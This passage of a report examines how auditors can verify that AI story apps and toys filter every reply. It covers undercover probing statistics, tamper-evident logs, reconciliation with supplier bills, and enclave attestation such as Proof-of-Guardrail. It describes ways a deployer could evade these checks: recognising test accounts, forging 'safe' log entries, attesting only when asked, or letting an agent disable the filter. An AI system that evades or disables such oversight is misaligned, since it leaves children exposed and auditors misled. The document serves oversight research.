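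All these calculations require the testers to know q and k, and they usually know neither. If the model's drafts were bad 2.9 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, a company with full coverage would deliver 0.29 percent bad replies, the same rate the testers expect from one with 95 percent coverage. The same happens if the filter catches 85.5 percent of bad drafts instead of 90. More probes can't distinguish between these explanations, because the expected rate is the same in every case. To estimate q, the testers would need the company's instructions and the same model, so that they could look at drafts before filtering. To estimate k, they would need to know the filter and its settings.

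One way around the problem is to compare routes. If two routes use the same model and instructions, q is the same for both, and a large difference in their rates of bad replies suggests that the filter treats them differently. Without knowing q or k in advance, the testers need roughly 500 probes of each route to tell a rate of 2 percent from one of 0.2 percent. They learn nothing from this comparison if both routes skip the filter.

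Harder prompts also reduce the number of probes needed. If the testers find prompts that produce a bad draft half the time, and the filter still catches 90 percent of those drafts, bad responses would get through on 5 percent of probes with full coverage and 7.25 percent with 95 percent coverage. The same formula then gives about 660 probes, though the testers still have to know q and k for those prompts.

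Testing works best when a company has named a publicly available filter, along with its version and settings. The testers can then run the filter themselves and look for harmless passages that it always blocks by mistake. Such passages are probably not rare, given how often Llama Guard 3 flagged safe text in the test by Jin and colleagues. If the app delivers one of these passages word for word, that reply almost certainly skipped the filter. At 95 percent coverage, 59 attempts to have the app repeat a passage would give the testers a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). They would not need q or a panel of scorers. However, many apps won't repeat a passage on request, and the testers couldn't distinguish an unannounced change to the filter from a gap in coverage.

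### Noticing that the model has changed

An undercover test is out of date once the company changes the app's model, and companies rarely announce such changes. Statistical tests can detect a change from the replies alone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a service and to a reference copy of the model it was supposed to run. Their test checks whether replies resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, as they should if both sets come from the same model. To judge whether a difference is due to chance, the test shuffles the replies between the sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones.

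With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77 percent to detect various alterations of the model. When it was run on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. Those models are long out of date, but the method does not depend on them.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that such tests weaken when a provider makes the substitution hard to see, such as by using a compressed version of the same model or sending only some requests to a cheaper one. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigned to each word do better, but a toy never reveals those. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test to use on providers who try to spot auditors. It takes one reply to each of many natural-looking prompts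 and ranks it among replies from a genuine copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs a copy of the model, which rules out models available only through an API.

Someone testing an app can do without the reference copy and compare this month's replies with last month's. A clear difference means that the model, the instructions or the filter has changed, and that the whole test needs repeating. This comparison is poor at detecting that a company has switched off its filter. With q = 2% and k = 90%, the filter alters only 1.8 percent of replies, so removing it leaves the other 98.2 percent unchanged. The testers would have to use the difficult prompts, where the filter alters a larger share of replies.

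### What repeated inspections achieve

The United States has long used undercover checks to find shops that sell tobacco to minors. Under the Synar Amendment of 1992, each state must make unannounced visits every year to a random sample of tobacco retailers. Typically, a teenager working with the inspectors tries to buy a pack of cigarettes. If more than 20 percent of the shops sell to minors, the state risks losing part of a federal grant for preventing and treating addiction. The maximum penalty was originally 40 percent of the grant.

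The national average fell from about 40 percent in 1997 to below 10 percent by the early 2010s. Inspections don't account for all of the drop, because states also raised taxes, licensed shops and fined clerks in those years. But measuring it required repeated visits to shops chosen at random.

DiFranza and colleagues reported in 2001 that clerks in Massachusetts sold far more readily to teenage smokers who behaved as they normally did than to the non-smokers in the programme's standard test, who were not allowed to lie about their age or show identification. A shop could therefore pass inspection and still sell to the minors who wanted cigarettes. Tests of toys may overstate how often safeguards fail if testers ask worse questions than children do, but they can also understate it if an adult reading stiffly from a script stops before a bored child would.

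Consumer groups that test AI products lack the complete list to sample from and the automatic penalty that made Synar work. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Daily Voice reports that campaigners counted more than 50 on Amazon's American site. PIRG tested seven. After bad publicity, FoloToy lost its access to OpenAI's models and improved its bear, while Alilo promised a review and failed again. Two toys are too few to say what made the difference, but nothing obliged either company to improve. Retailers may change that, now that Amazon has removed some AI toys.

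### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice to the company, the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. The cars passed for years because the inspectors always tested in the same recognisable way.

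Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that the two Volkswagens they tested emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers wanted to know how clean the cars were in normal use and had not been looking for cheating software.

A deployer could do something similar if testers differ consistently from customers, and more easily than a carmaker, since it can change how it treats an account at any time. It could also do this unintentionally. A company that applies stricter settings to accounts that look suspicious, as a sensible precaution against abuse, would give testers a better-protected product than it gives families.

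Testers could enlist real families to check whether a company treats test accounts differently. Parents who have used the app for months could enter some of the fixed prompts from their own accounts, without a child present, while the testers enter the same prompts from new accounts. If the families get clearly worse replies, the company is treating the two groups differently, whatever its reason. Some products make the replies easy to collect. Common Sense Media notes that Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts, while its researchers had to record Miko 3 themselves. Families would have to agree to share the results, and the testers would first have to remove children's names and other identifying details.

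### Legal risks for testers

Undercover testers often break a company's terms of service, which may forbid giving false information, sending automated requests or trying to get around safeguards. The company usually responds by closing the account, which can ruin a study halfway through. It could also sue for breach of contract, and even a weak lawsuit would be a serious burden for a small consumer group.

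In the United States, testers have long worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, but the risk has shrunk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington found that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy may not protect someone who checks whether an AI teddy bear talks about sex, because the department defined such research in terms of security flaws. A company can also still sue for breach of contract.

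Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if the researchers test products in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The proposal is aimed mainly at the big model developers. For the example app, both the deployer and the model supplier would have to make this promise, since a tester's prompts could get the deployer into trouble for breaking the supplier's rules.

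Sexual content carries the greatest legal risk. A tester who poses as a child and steers an app towards sexual role play may cause it to produce material that is illegal to create or possess, and in some countries, including Canada, the law covers written text. Steel and colleagues left child sexual abuse material out of their audit because of its legal status, although it was the first of the seven kinds of harm in the Canadian bill they used. Consumer groups that test children's products can't avoid sexual content so easily. They should take legal advice before the first conversation and agree on a point at which testers stop, even if stopping early keeps the worst failures out of the results.

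## Checking the company's logs

Undercover testers see only the finished reply, so they have to guess whether a filter checked it. The company can look this up if its software logged the result at the time. Outsiders who can see these logs no longer need to know how often the model misbehaves or how good the filter is. But the company writes its own logs, so someone may have edited an entry later, and some replies may never have been logged. Edits are fairly easy to detect, but finding a missing entry usually requires a second record kept by someone else.

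### What to record about each reply

In the example app, every reply should leave an entry like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps an auditor find |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Reply 104,233, plus the model supplier's own request number | Replies that only one company recorded |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 19:42:07 | Outages |
| Route | Story, voice, English, ages 3 to 5 | Parts of the product that skip the filter |
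| Hash (a fingerprint of the delivered text) | 9f3a… | Text that changed after the check |
| Filter, version and settings | Llama Guard 3 8B, all categories on | A substituted or weakened filter |
| Verdict | Safe, unsafe or no answer | Replies the app let through when the filter failed |
| Action | Delivered, replaced or blocked | Verdicts the app ignored |

At roughly 300 bytes per entry, a log of one year's 73 million replies takes up about 22 gigabytes. That would fit on a phone, so even a company of six can afford to store it.

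A log can show skipped checks if the app's server opens an entry as soon as each request arrives and the content filter adds its verdict later. A reply that skips the filter then has an entry with no verdict. If the filter writes the whole log, that reply isn't recorded.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards, asks for part of this in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). It tells auditors of companies that build on AI models to look for logs tagged with the software version and for a record of calls to the model. The guidelines' six steps for auditing output checks cover whether the checks exist, how well they resist attack and whether the company reviews them, but none compares the number of checks with the number of replies. An auditor who followed only those steps could pass the leaky app, which sends one reply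 in 20 around its filter.

### Making later edits visible

A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

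Suppose the log has four entries:

- A: reply 1, safe, delivered
- B: reply 2, no answer from the filter, delivered
- C: reply 3, unsafe, replaced
- D: reply 4, safe, delivered

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. Writing H for the hash function and + for joining two strings, the software computes:

1. h₁ = H(A)
2. h₂ = H(h₁ + B)
3. h₃ = H(h₂ + C)
4. h₄ = H(h₃ + D)

At midnight the company sends h₄ to an outside auditor. A week later a parent complains about reply 2, and an employee changes "no answer" in entry B to "safe". That changes h₂, and therefore h₃ and h₄, so the chain no longer ends in the value the auditor holds. Without a copy outside the company, the employee could recalculate these three hashes and nobody would notice.

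Checking one entry in a chain means recalculating every later hash, which is tedious in a log of 200,000. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes this quicker by combining the hashes in pairs:

1. Hash each entry: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
2. Hash the pairs: ab = H(a + b), cd = H(c + d).
3. Hash the results: root = H(ab + cd).

The company sends the auditor only the root. To prove later that entry C was in the log, it hands over C and the hashes d and ab. The auditor hashes C, joins the result to d and hashes again to get cd, then joins ab to cd, hashes once more and compares the result with the root. The company has to supply two hashes for a log of four entries and 18 for a log of 200,000. The auditor never sees the other entries, which protects privacy when they concern other people's children.

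The company can still rewrite any log entry before it sends the root that covers it, so sending a root every night gives more protection than sending one every month. The company could also send different roots to different people, but the recipients would discover this by comparing the roots they received.

Neither method can detect an event that the company never recorded. If the app delivered a fifth reply by a route that writes no log, the chain would still end in h₄, the root would still be correct, and the four entries would pass every test the auditor can run on them. The methods also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the software had written "safe" beside reply 2 without running the filter, the hashes would still match.

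### Comparing the log with the supplier's bill

Accountants look for missing entries by reconciliation, which means comparing two records kept by different people. A shopkeeper who pockets cash can leave the sale off the till roll, but the wholesaler's invoices still list the goods. For the example app, the model supplier keeps the second record. Suppliers usually charge by the amount of text, but they also count requests, and must do so even when they keep none of the content.

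Suppose that on one day the supplier's bill shows 200,000 replies from the model and the filter's record shows 188,000 checks. Up to 12,000 replies, or 6 percent, need explaining. Many of them may never have reached a family. Connections drop, and the app asks again. Parents close the app before the story is ready, and the app throws the draft away. A company may also save time by having the filter check several short chat replies in one batch, which the filter's record counts as a single check. After going through the records, an auditor might end up with something like this:

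| Cause | Replies on the bill | Checks in the filter's record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after dropped connections | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Drafts discarded because the family had left | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Chat replies checked four at a time | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| No explanation found | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Everything else | 187,000 | 187,000 | 0 |
| Total | 200,000 | 188,000 | 12,000 |

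The auditor should focus on the 1,500 unfiltered replies and check when they were sent. The app delivers that many in about 11 minutes on average, so a short outage could account for all of them. If they all fall between 19:10 and 19:20, the filter probably went down at bedtime and the app kept sending replies without it. If they are spread over the day but all come from the chat mode in Polish, somebody forgot to connect the filter to that mode.

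The auditor should also check the innocent explanations. A company could label a reply "retry" when it skipped the filter. A real retry is followed a few seconds later by a second request with the same content, so the auditor can draw a few hundred of the 5,000 at random and look for those second requests.

Totals can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If the example app filtered narration scripts separately, as Gramms does, and 20,000 of the 188,000 checks were of scripts, the filter would have checked only 168,000 different replies, and the gap would be 32,000. Streaming has the same effect when the filter checks a reply in chunks and logs each chunk separately. Stored replies and replies from a backup supplier don't appear on the main supplier's bill, so they can go unfiltered without widening the gap.

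The auditor can solve this problem by matching individual replies instead of totals. If each log entry includes the supplier's request number, the auditor can check that every number on the supplier's list has a filter verdict or a reason for not having one. The auditor should get a list directly from every supplier the company pays.

### When the company runs its own filter

Reconciliation is strongest when another firm runs the filter, because its bill gives an independent count of the checks. Many deployers have no such bill. FoloToy told PIRG in 2025 that it does not use OpenAI's filters and has developed its own moderation system, according to Landymore. That system may work well, and it may suit a toy better than a general filter would. But the count of checks then comes from the company whose promise is in question, and that company could use a program to fabricate 200,000 "safe" log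 entries in a few seconds.

Some companies have no outside model supplier either. Miko's engineers told the Atlanta television station WSB-TV that the Miko Mini robot uses a model designed from scratch, whereas some toys adapt a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT's. If so, both sides of the comparison would come from the same company.

An auditor can still look for side effects of running the filter, such as its use of computing power, which small companies generally rent. If each check occupies a processor for half a second, 200,000 checks a day take about 28 hours of processor time. A cloud bill for only ten hours a day would be hard to reconcile with the log unless the company batched its checks. A bill for 30 hours would be much weaker evidence that the checks ran, since the processor could have been idle or doing other work.

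Rejected drafts leave a better trace, because the supplier counts the request for a new draft each time the filter stops one. With the rates used earlier (2 percent of drafts bad, 90 percent of those caught), 200,000 first drafts lead to about 3,600 replacements. If the replacements stopped for two weeks in March, the filter was probably off for those two weeks, even if the log shows otherwise. A company that knew about this test could fake the extra requests, but it would have to pay for drafts it didn't need. A more reliable solution is to have the hardware sign a record of each check, so that the count no longer depends on trusting the company.

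### Two toys whose model is in doubt

Reconciliation assumes that everybody knows which supplier to ask. With AI toys this can be surprisingly hard to find out.

Less than two weeks after OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, according to Landymore, the company's Kumma bear was back on sale and running OpenAI's GPT-5 models. FoloToy advertised access to GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, by Landymore, gives three possible explanations. FoloToy's claim may be false. The company may have opened a new account under another name, which would not have been difficult, since PIRG found that OpenAI asked new developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. Or it may be using one of the models that OpenAI publishes for anyone to run on their own computers.

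An auditor would have to proceed differently in each case. If the claim is false, some other supplier has the count. If there is a second account, OpenAI has the count under a name that nobody has thought to look for. If FoloToy runs a published model itself, no supplier has a count. OpenAI and FoloToy could both be accurately reporting what their own records show, so a supplier's statement that it has cut off a deployer is weak evidence of which model the toy uses.

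The Alilo bunny raises the same difficulty. WSB-TV found that its box names OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but the manufacturer in Shenzhen did not answer the station's questions. OpenAI could test the label by searching its traffic for Alilo's name or web domain. A match would be good evidence that the label is right, but the label could still be right if the search found nothing. Each request to OpenAI carries a secret key belonging to whoever pays for the account, which could be a contractor that built the toy's software or a reseller that supplies many toymakers. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so the bunny's requests might never appear among those from OpenAI's direct customers. It is also possible that the manufacturer changed models after printing the box.

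The Alilo bunny's behaviour can't show whose model it runs on. When a WSB-TV producer asked it where the matches were, it declined to help, but on another occasion it answered a similar question by suggesting a kitchen drawer near the stove. Any chatbot with weak safeguards might do that. By December 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had all announced that they would stop selling Alilo, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026), but families who already own the toy still don't know whose model it uses. The quickest way to find out would be for Alilo to give an auditor its account number with the model's supplier, which the supplier could confirm in minutes.

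### Receipts held by users

Families have a record that does not depend on any supplier, because they know which replies they received. An auditor can use it to test the log from the other end:

1. The company sends the auditor the root of its log for the month.
2. Only then does the auditor choose 300 replies that users really received.
3. The auditor looks for each one in the log, by its identifier and the hash of its text.
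4. For each reply, the company supplies the few hashes that connect the entry to the root.

The order matters because a company that knew the 300 replies in advance could add any that were missing from the log. If the auditor finds all 300, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of replies are missing. The calculation is the same as for 300 clean replies in an undercover test, but the result is much more useful here. Testers who saw only the replies needed about 17,400 to notice that 5 percent had skipped the filter. If the skipped replies are missing from the log, an auditor with receipts for just 59 replies has a 95 percent chance of noticing.

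All this depends on a random sample, which is hard to get. Parents who volunteer for such a study probably read the stories themselves, speak the main language and use the ordinary settings. Only the company has the full list of customers, but it shouldn't choose who takes part. The auditor could draw account numbers at random and have the company forward the invitations, though many families will ignore them. Replies from the same family also resemble each other. With ten replies from each of 30 families and the moderate similarity assumed earlier (r = 0.1), 300 receipts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.9 percent.

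Random receipts are also bad at finding short failures. If the filter was off for only two hours in a year, 300 receipts spread over that year would all miss the outage about 93 percent of the time. The supplier's bill would show it immediately if somebody compared the two records hour by hour. But receipts catch replies from accounts the auditor doesn't know about, so it makes sense to use both.

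One extra space changes the hash and breaks the match, so the company has to specify in advance exactly which characters it hashes. With a talking toy, families hear the reply and may have no text to match. Weisbaum's *Unsafe Toys* relays PIRG's advice that parents find out whether a toy shares transcripts of its conversations. Such transcripts could serve as receipts, but they come from the company and may omit the same replies as the log. An occasional sound recording would guard against such omissions.

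The company could log every reply accurately but invent the verdicts, so an entry marked "safe" does not show that the filter ran. If the filter is publicly available, the auditor can run the same version on the 300 texts. Llama Guard 3, for example, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word serves as a score. The app could send this score with each reply, and the family's device could save it for the auditor to compare. The company can't guess hundreds of scores to three decimal places, so if the scores match, the company must have run the filter on those replies before sending them. The auditor has to allow some tolerance because scores vary slightly between computers. This seems to be the strongest evidence an outsider can get without special hardware, and the company has to do little more than name its filter and send one extra number with each reply.

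A toy could even enforce the rule by playing only replies that arrive with a log receipt. Google's Chrome browser does something similar. It rejects most websites' security certificates unless public logs have recorded them, so website owners make sure they get logged. The check would be weaker in a toy because the deployer writes the software on both the toy and the server, whereas the browser and the website belong to different companies.

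### Logs of children's conversations

A story app's complete logs contain children's names, fears, bedtimes and anything else they mention. Toys may pick up more than the child says to them. According to Daily Voice, PIRG found in 2026 that Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever the toys were on.

Logs like these can leak. In 2017 security researchers found that the maker of CloudPets, stuffed animals that let parents and children exchange voice messages, had left the details of more than 800,000 accounts in an unprotected database. Strangers could also use the database to reach about two million recordings. A company of six people is unlikely to protect its logs better than most companies do, and the surest way to prevent a leak is not to store them.

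Families can't rely on a toy's answers to find out what it keeps. The Alilo bunny told WSB-TV's reporter that it couldn't remember his name, but repeated the name about four minutes later, after he said an adult allowed it. An ordinary explanation is that apps typically send the earlier part of a conversation back to the model with each new message. But the app still has to hold that text somewhere during the session, and the bunny's answer didn't show whether anyone deleted it afterwards.

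Privacy laws limit how long companies can keep personal data. COPPA lets them keep a child's personal information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for. Since April 2026 they have also needed a written policy that gives the purpose and a date for deletion. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the US government accused it of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete transcripts when parents asked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. Neither law forbids a log of filter checks. A company could list checking its filter as a purpose and set a deletion date, but it would need to explain why that purpose requires the full text.

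The log mostly doesn't need to contain the text of conversations. A hash-only log has every field in the table above but none of the words, and it still supports reconciliation and receipts. It also lets the company delete conversations while keeping the log tamper-proof. Deleting a conversation at a parent's request would break a chain that contained the conversations themselves, but it leaves a chain of hashes intact.

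However, hashes do not hide short or predictable texts. Anyone who suspects that a reply had the form "Goodnight, Mia!" can hash that sentence with 10,000 common names in place of "Mia" in well under a second and see which one matches. The standard defence is to add a long random string, called a salt, to each text before hashing. If only the family's device keeps the salt, the company can't recover the texts from its own log. The other fields need care too, because a list of times and routes linked to an account number shows when a child was awake. Under the GDPR, even salted hashes may count as personal data while somebody can still connect them to a person.

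A hash-only log is enough to check a promise to screen every reply, because it shows whether the filter ran. Its bigger drawback is that it shows almost nothing about whether the filter works. Without the text of the replies, nobody can estimate the catch rate from the log, and an auditor can investigate a complaint only if the parent kept the text. A sensible compromise would be to keep hashes for a year, full text for perhaps 30 days, and a small random sample of the text for longer from families who have agreed to it.

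### Who has to keep logs

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such records, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the system in their work, which the Act calls "deployers". Under the Act, the company behind the example app would be a provider rather than a deployer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that a company also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

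These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI was not postponed and has applied since August 2026, but it does not require a log.

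The logging duty would probably not apply to most story apps even after those dates. In education, Annex III mainly covers systems that decide on admissions, assess students or watch for cheating. It might cover a reading tutor that grades pupils in schools, but not a bedtime story app. A talking toy could count as high-risk under the product rules if EU toy law requires an outside body to assess it, but manufacturers that follow the recognised standards can often assess their toys themselves. Even a company with a high-risk system would not necessarily have to log each verdict of its filter, because Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks but does not specify the details.

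Other laws address the logging of safeguards only indirectly or not at all. China's Cybersecurity Law, which matters because many AI toys come from Chinese companies, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Those logs can show when a server sent something, but they don't have to show whether a filter had checked it. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. They will have to count those referrals, but not the replies they screened. COPPA does not require companies to log safeguards.

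The example app's owners may therefore promise to screen every reply but keep no record of the screening. A regulator can demand the company's logs, but they would then contain no records of screening to check.

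## Cryptographic proof that a filter ran

Special hardware can remove much of the need to trust a company's own filter logs. It can sign a statement that a particular program produced a particular reply, and the company can't forge that statement. If the program's source code is public and the program always runs the filter before releasing a reply, a valid signature shows that the filter ran.

### How technical attestation works

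A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the computer's operator can't read or change a program inside it. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent them out. Amazon calls its version Nitro Enclaves. A technical attestation is a hardware-signed statement about a program in an enclave.

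The example app could use one like this:

1. The company publishes the source code of a small program, the wrapper, which sends every draft through the filter and releases only drafts that pass. Anyone can build the wrapper from the source and compute its hash.
2. The company loads the wrapper into the enclave, and the hardware hashes what it has loaded. This hash is the measurement. Changing one line of code, or one filter setting stored with it, changes the measurement.
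3. The company then loads its private material, such as its instructions to the model. The measurement doesn't cover this material, so the company can keep it secret.
4. A child asks for a story. The wrapper gets a draft from the model supplier, runs the filter and settles on a reply.
5. The wrapper hashes the child's message and the reply together. The hardware signs this hash and the measurement with a key that never leaves the hardware.
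6. The family's device checks that the signature is valid, that the measurement is that of the published wrapper, and that the hash matches the message it sent and the reply it received.

If all three checks succeed, the published wrapper produced this reply to this message. The company could still answer a repeated request with an old reply and its attestation, but the device can prevent that by adding a random number to each message.

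### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Proof-of-Guardrail, to catch deployers who advertise a public filter but skip or alter it. They didn't want deployers to have to open their products to inspection to prove that the filter ran, because a deployer's instructions to the model are often trade secrets.

For their experiments, the researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks with a language model and other tools, in a Nitro enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1, which it could reach only through a small server inside the enclave. The server applied the filter to everything that passed through it. The researchers turned streaming off so that the filter always saw a whole reply before the user did. They tried Llama Guard 3 8B as the filter, and also Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

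They then simulated cheating by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the reply 100 times. Verification caught all 210 attempts. This is reassuring but not surprising, because any correct use of hashes and signatures would catch them. The simulations did not include looking for a flaw in the wrapper, which a deployer who knew the system well would be more likely to do.

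The enclave slowed everything down by 25 to 38 percent:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a chat reply | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a factual answer | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. Overall, a filtered chat reply arrived after about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. A family waiting for a bedtime story would hardly notice the difference. Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and the extra network steps inside the enclave. Reply times varied considerably between requests, so the exact percentages may not mean much.

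The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, whereas the same agent could have run without an enclave on a machine that cost $0.0104 an hour. The enclave machine costs 18.5 times as much, mainly because the whole program, including its own copy of the Linux kernel, has to fit in memory. That is about $1,700 a year instead of $91, which a company paying six salaries can surely afford. One machine might be able to sign all of the example app's replies, since 200,000 signatures at a tenth of a second each take about five and a half hours, but the company might need a second machine when use peaks at bedtime.

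### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof says nothing about how good the filter is. In these experiments, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of only 0.56 on unsafe content. F1 combines recall, another name for the catch rate (0.54 here), with precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe (0.59). It is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

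An ordinary average of precision and recall would overrate useless filters. If 2 percent of replies are bad, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. Their average is 0.51, but the F1 score is 0.04.

If the example app used Llama Guard 3 with attestation, 2 percent of its drafts were bad, and the filter did as well on stories as on chatbot conversations, families would receive 1,840 bad replies a day, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it. Jin and colleagues warn deployers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety. They add that a malicious deployer can study a public filter and search for harmful text that gets past it. A story app has little reason to do that, so carelessness is probably the bigger risk.

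The wrapper may also have flaws. OpenClaw can run commands, and the measurement doesn't cover the deployer's private agent, so a badly written wrapper might let the agent switch off the filter from inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private material to text, such as instructions to the model. That would seriously restrict an agent but would hardly affect a story app. Someone competent still has to read the wrapper's source code, and reread it after every update, because each update produces a new measurement.

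In the experiments, the filter model ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an online service that gives access to many models. The attestation therefore covered the wrapper's request to OpenRouter and how the wrapper used the answer, but not whether OpenRouter ran Llama Guard 3.

Running the filter inside the enclave would close this gap, but Nitro Enclaves have no graphics processor (GPU), and language models are slow without one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as the filter, in a Nitro enclave. It processed 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. If the example app's replies average 400 tokens, or about 300 words, checking all of them at those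 prices would cost roughly $4,600 a day in the enclave and $96 on the GPU. The real cost would probably be lower, because a filter mostly processes input, which is faster than generating text. Some newer GPUs can run as part of an enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to cut the extra cost to as little as a factor of five.

Finally, everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the maker of the hardware, because anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false attestations. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, sometimes by tampering with the memory chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia explicitly excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its protected GPUs are meant to guard against. Physical attacks are less of a concern for the example app, whose six employees have no physical access to Amazon's machines.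 Amazon could cheat, but it has no obvious reason to for a small customer. A toymaker that runs its own servers has physical access to them, so its attestations deserve less confidence.

### Who would refuse a reply without proof?

A proof that the filter ran on one reply doesn't show that it ran on the others. The example app could run an attested wrapper for its stories and an ordinary server for its chat mode, and every proof it issued would be valid. In a demonstration by Jin and colleagues, users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram received a proof only if they asked for one or the bot offered one. A dishonest deployer could answer ordinary messages from an unprotected server and use the enclave only when a user asked for proof, much as Volkswagen's cars ran their emissions controls fully only during tests.

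Proofs about single replies cover every reply only if something rejects any reply that arrives without a proof. The program inside the enclave can do this itself. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system that lets an AI agent send a user's data to outside services only after recording what it is sending, to whom and why. A second enclave keeps the records. When the researchers deliberately made the recording fail, the program sent nothing. On 723 test tasks, recording added 0.44 percent to the average time, or about 43 milliseconds per record.

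CORDE protects privacy and doesn't record ordinary replies to the user, but a story app could adapt the design so that a reply leaves the enclave only after the program has recorded the filter's verdict. The record keeper handled about 877 records a second, far more than the two or three replies a second that the example app sends on average. CORDE also numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number on request. A family that received 40 records and a signed latest number of 41 would know that one was missing.

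*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a similar system for regulators' test environments. A monitor in an enclave checks each action before the agent takes it and records the action and the verdict, even for blocked actions. Several regulators can then check the same record without trusting each other. Producing this evidence adds less than 1 percent to the running time.

None of this stops a company from sending replies that bypass the enclave. Something outside the enclave has to reject those replies, and few things could do that.

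The obvious place to check the proofs is the app or toy itself, but the deployer can remove that check in any update, just as it can remove a check for log receipts. It would be most tempted to do so when the filter breaks down at bedtime and the check is about to silence thousands of toys. A programmer using a business service might notice that proofs had stopped arriving, but a four-year-old won't, and most parents would never look.

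The model supplier could encrypt each draft so that only the attested wrapper could read it. The deployer's other servers would then have no drafts to send. According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute service already gives credentials only to servers that pass attestation, and in 2025 Anthropic sketched a scheme in which a key server releases keys only to software with the right measurement. A supplier that did this for deployers would block most ways around the filter, but it couldn't stop a deployer from getting unfiltered drafts from a competing supplier.

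*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that could prevent a model from running without the required safeguards. The proposal is intended for international security, and the chips would still have to be developed.

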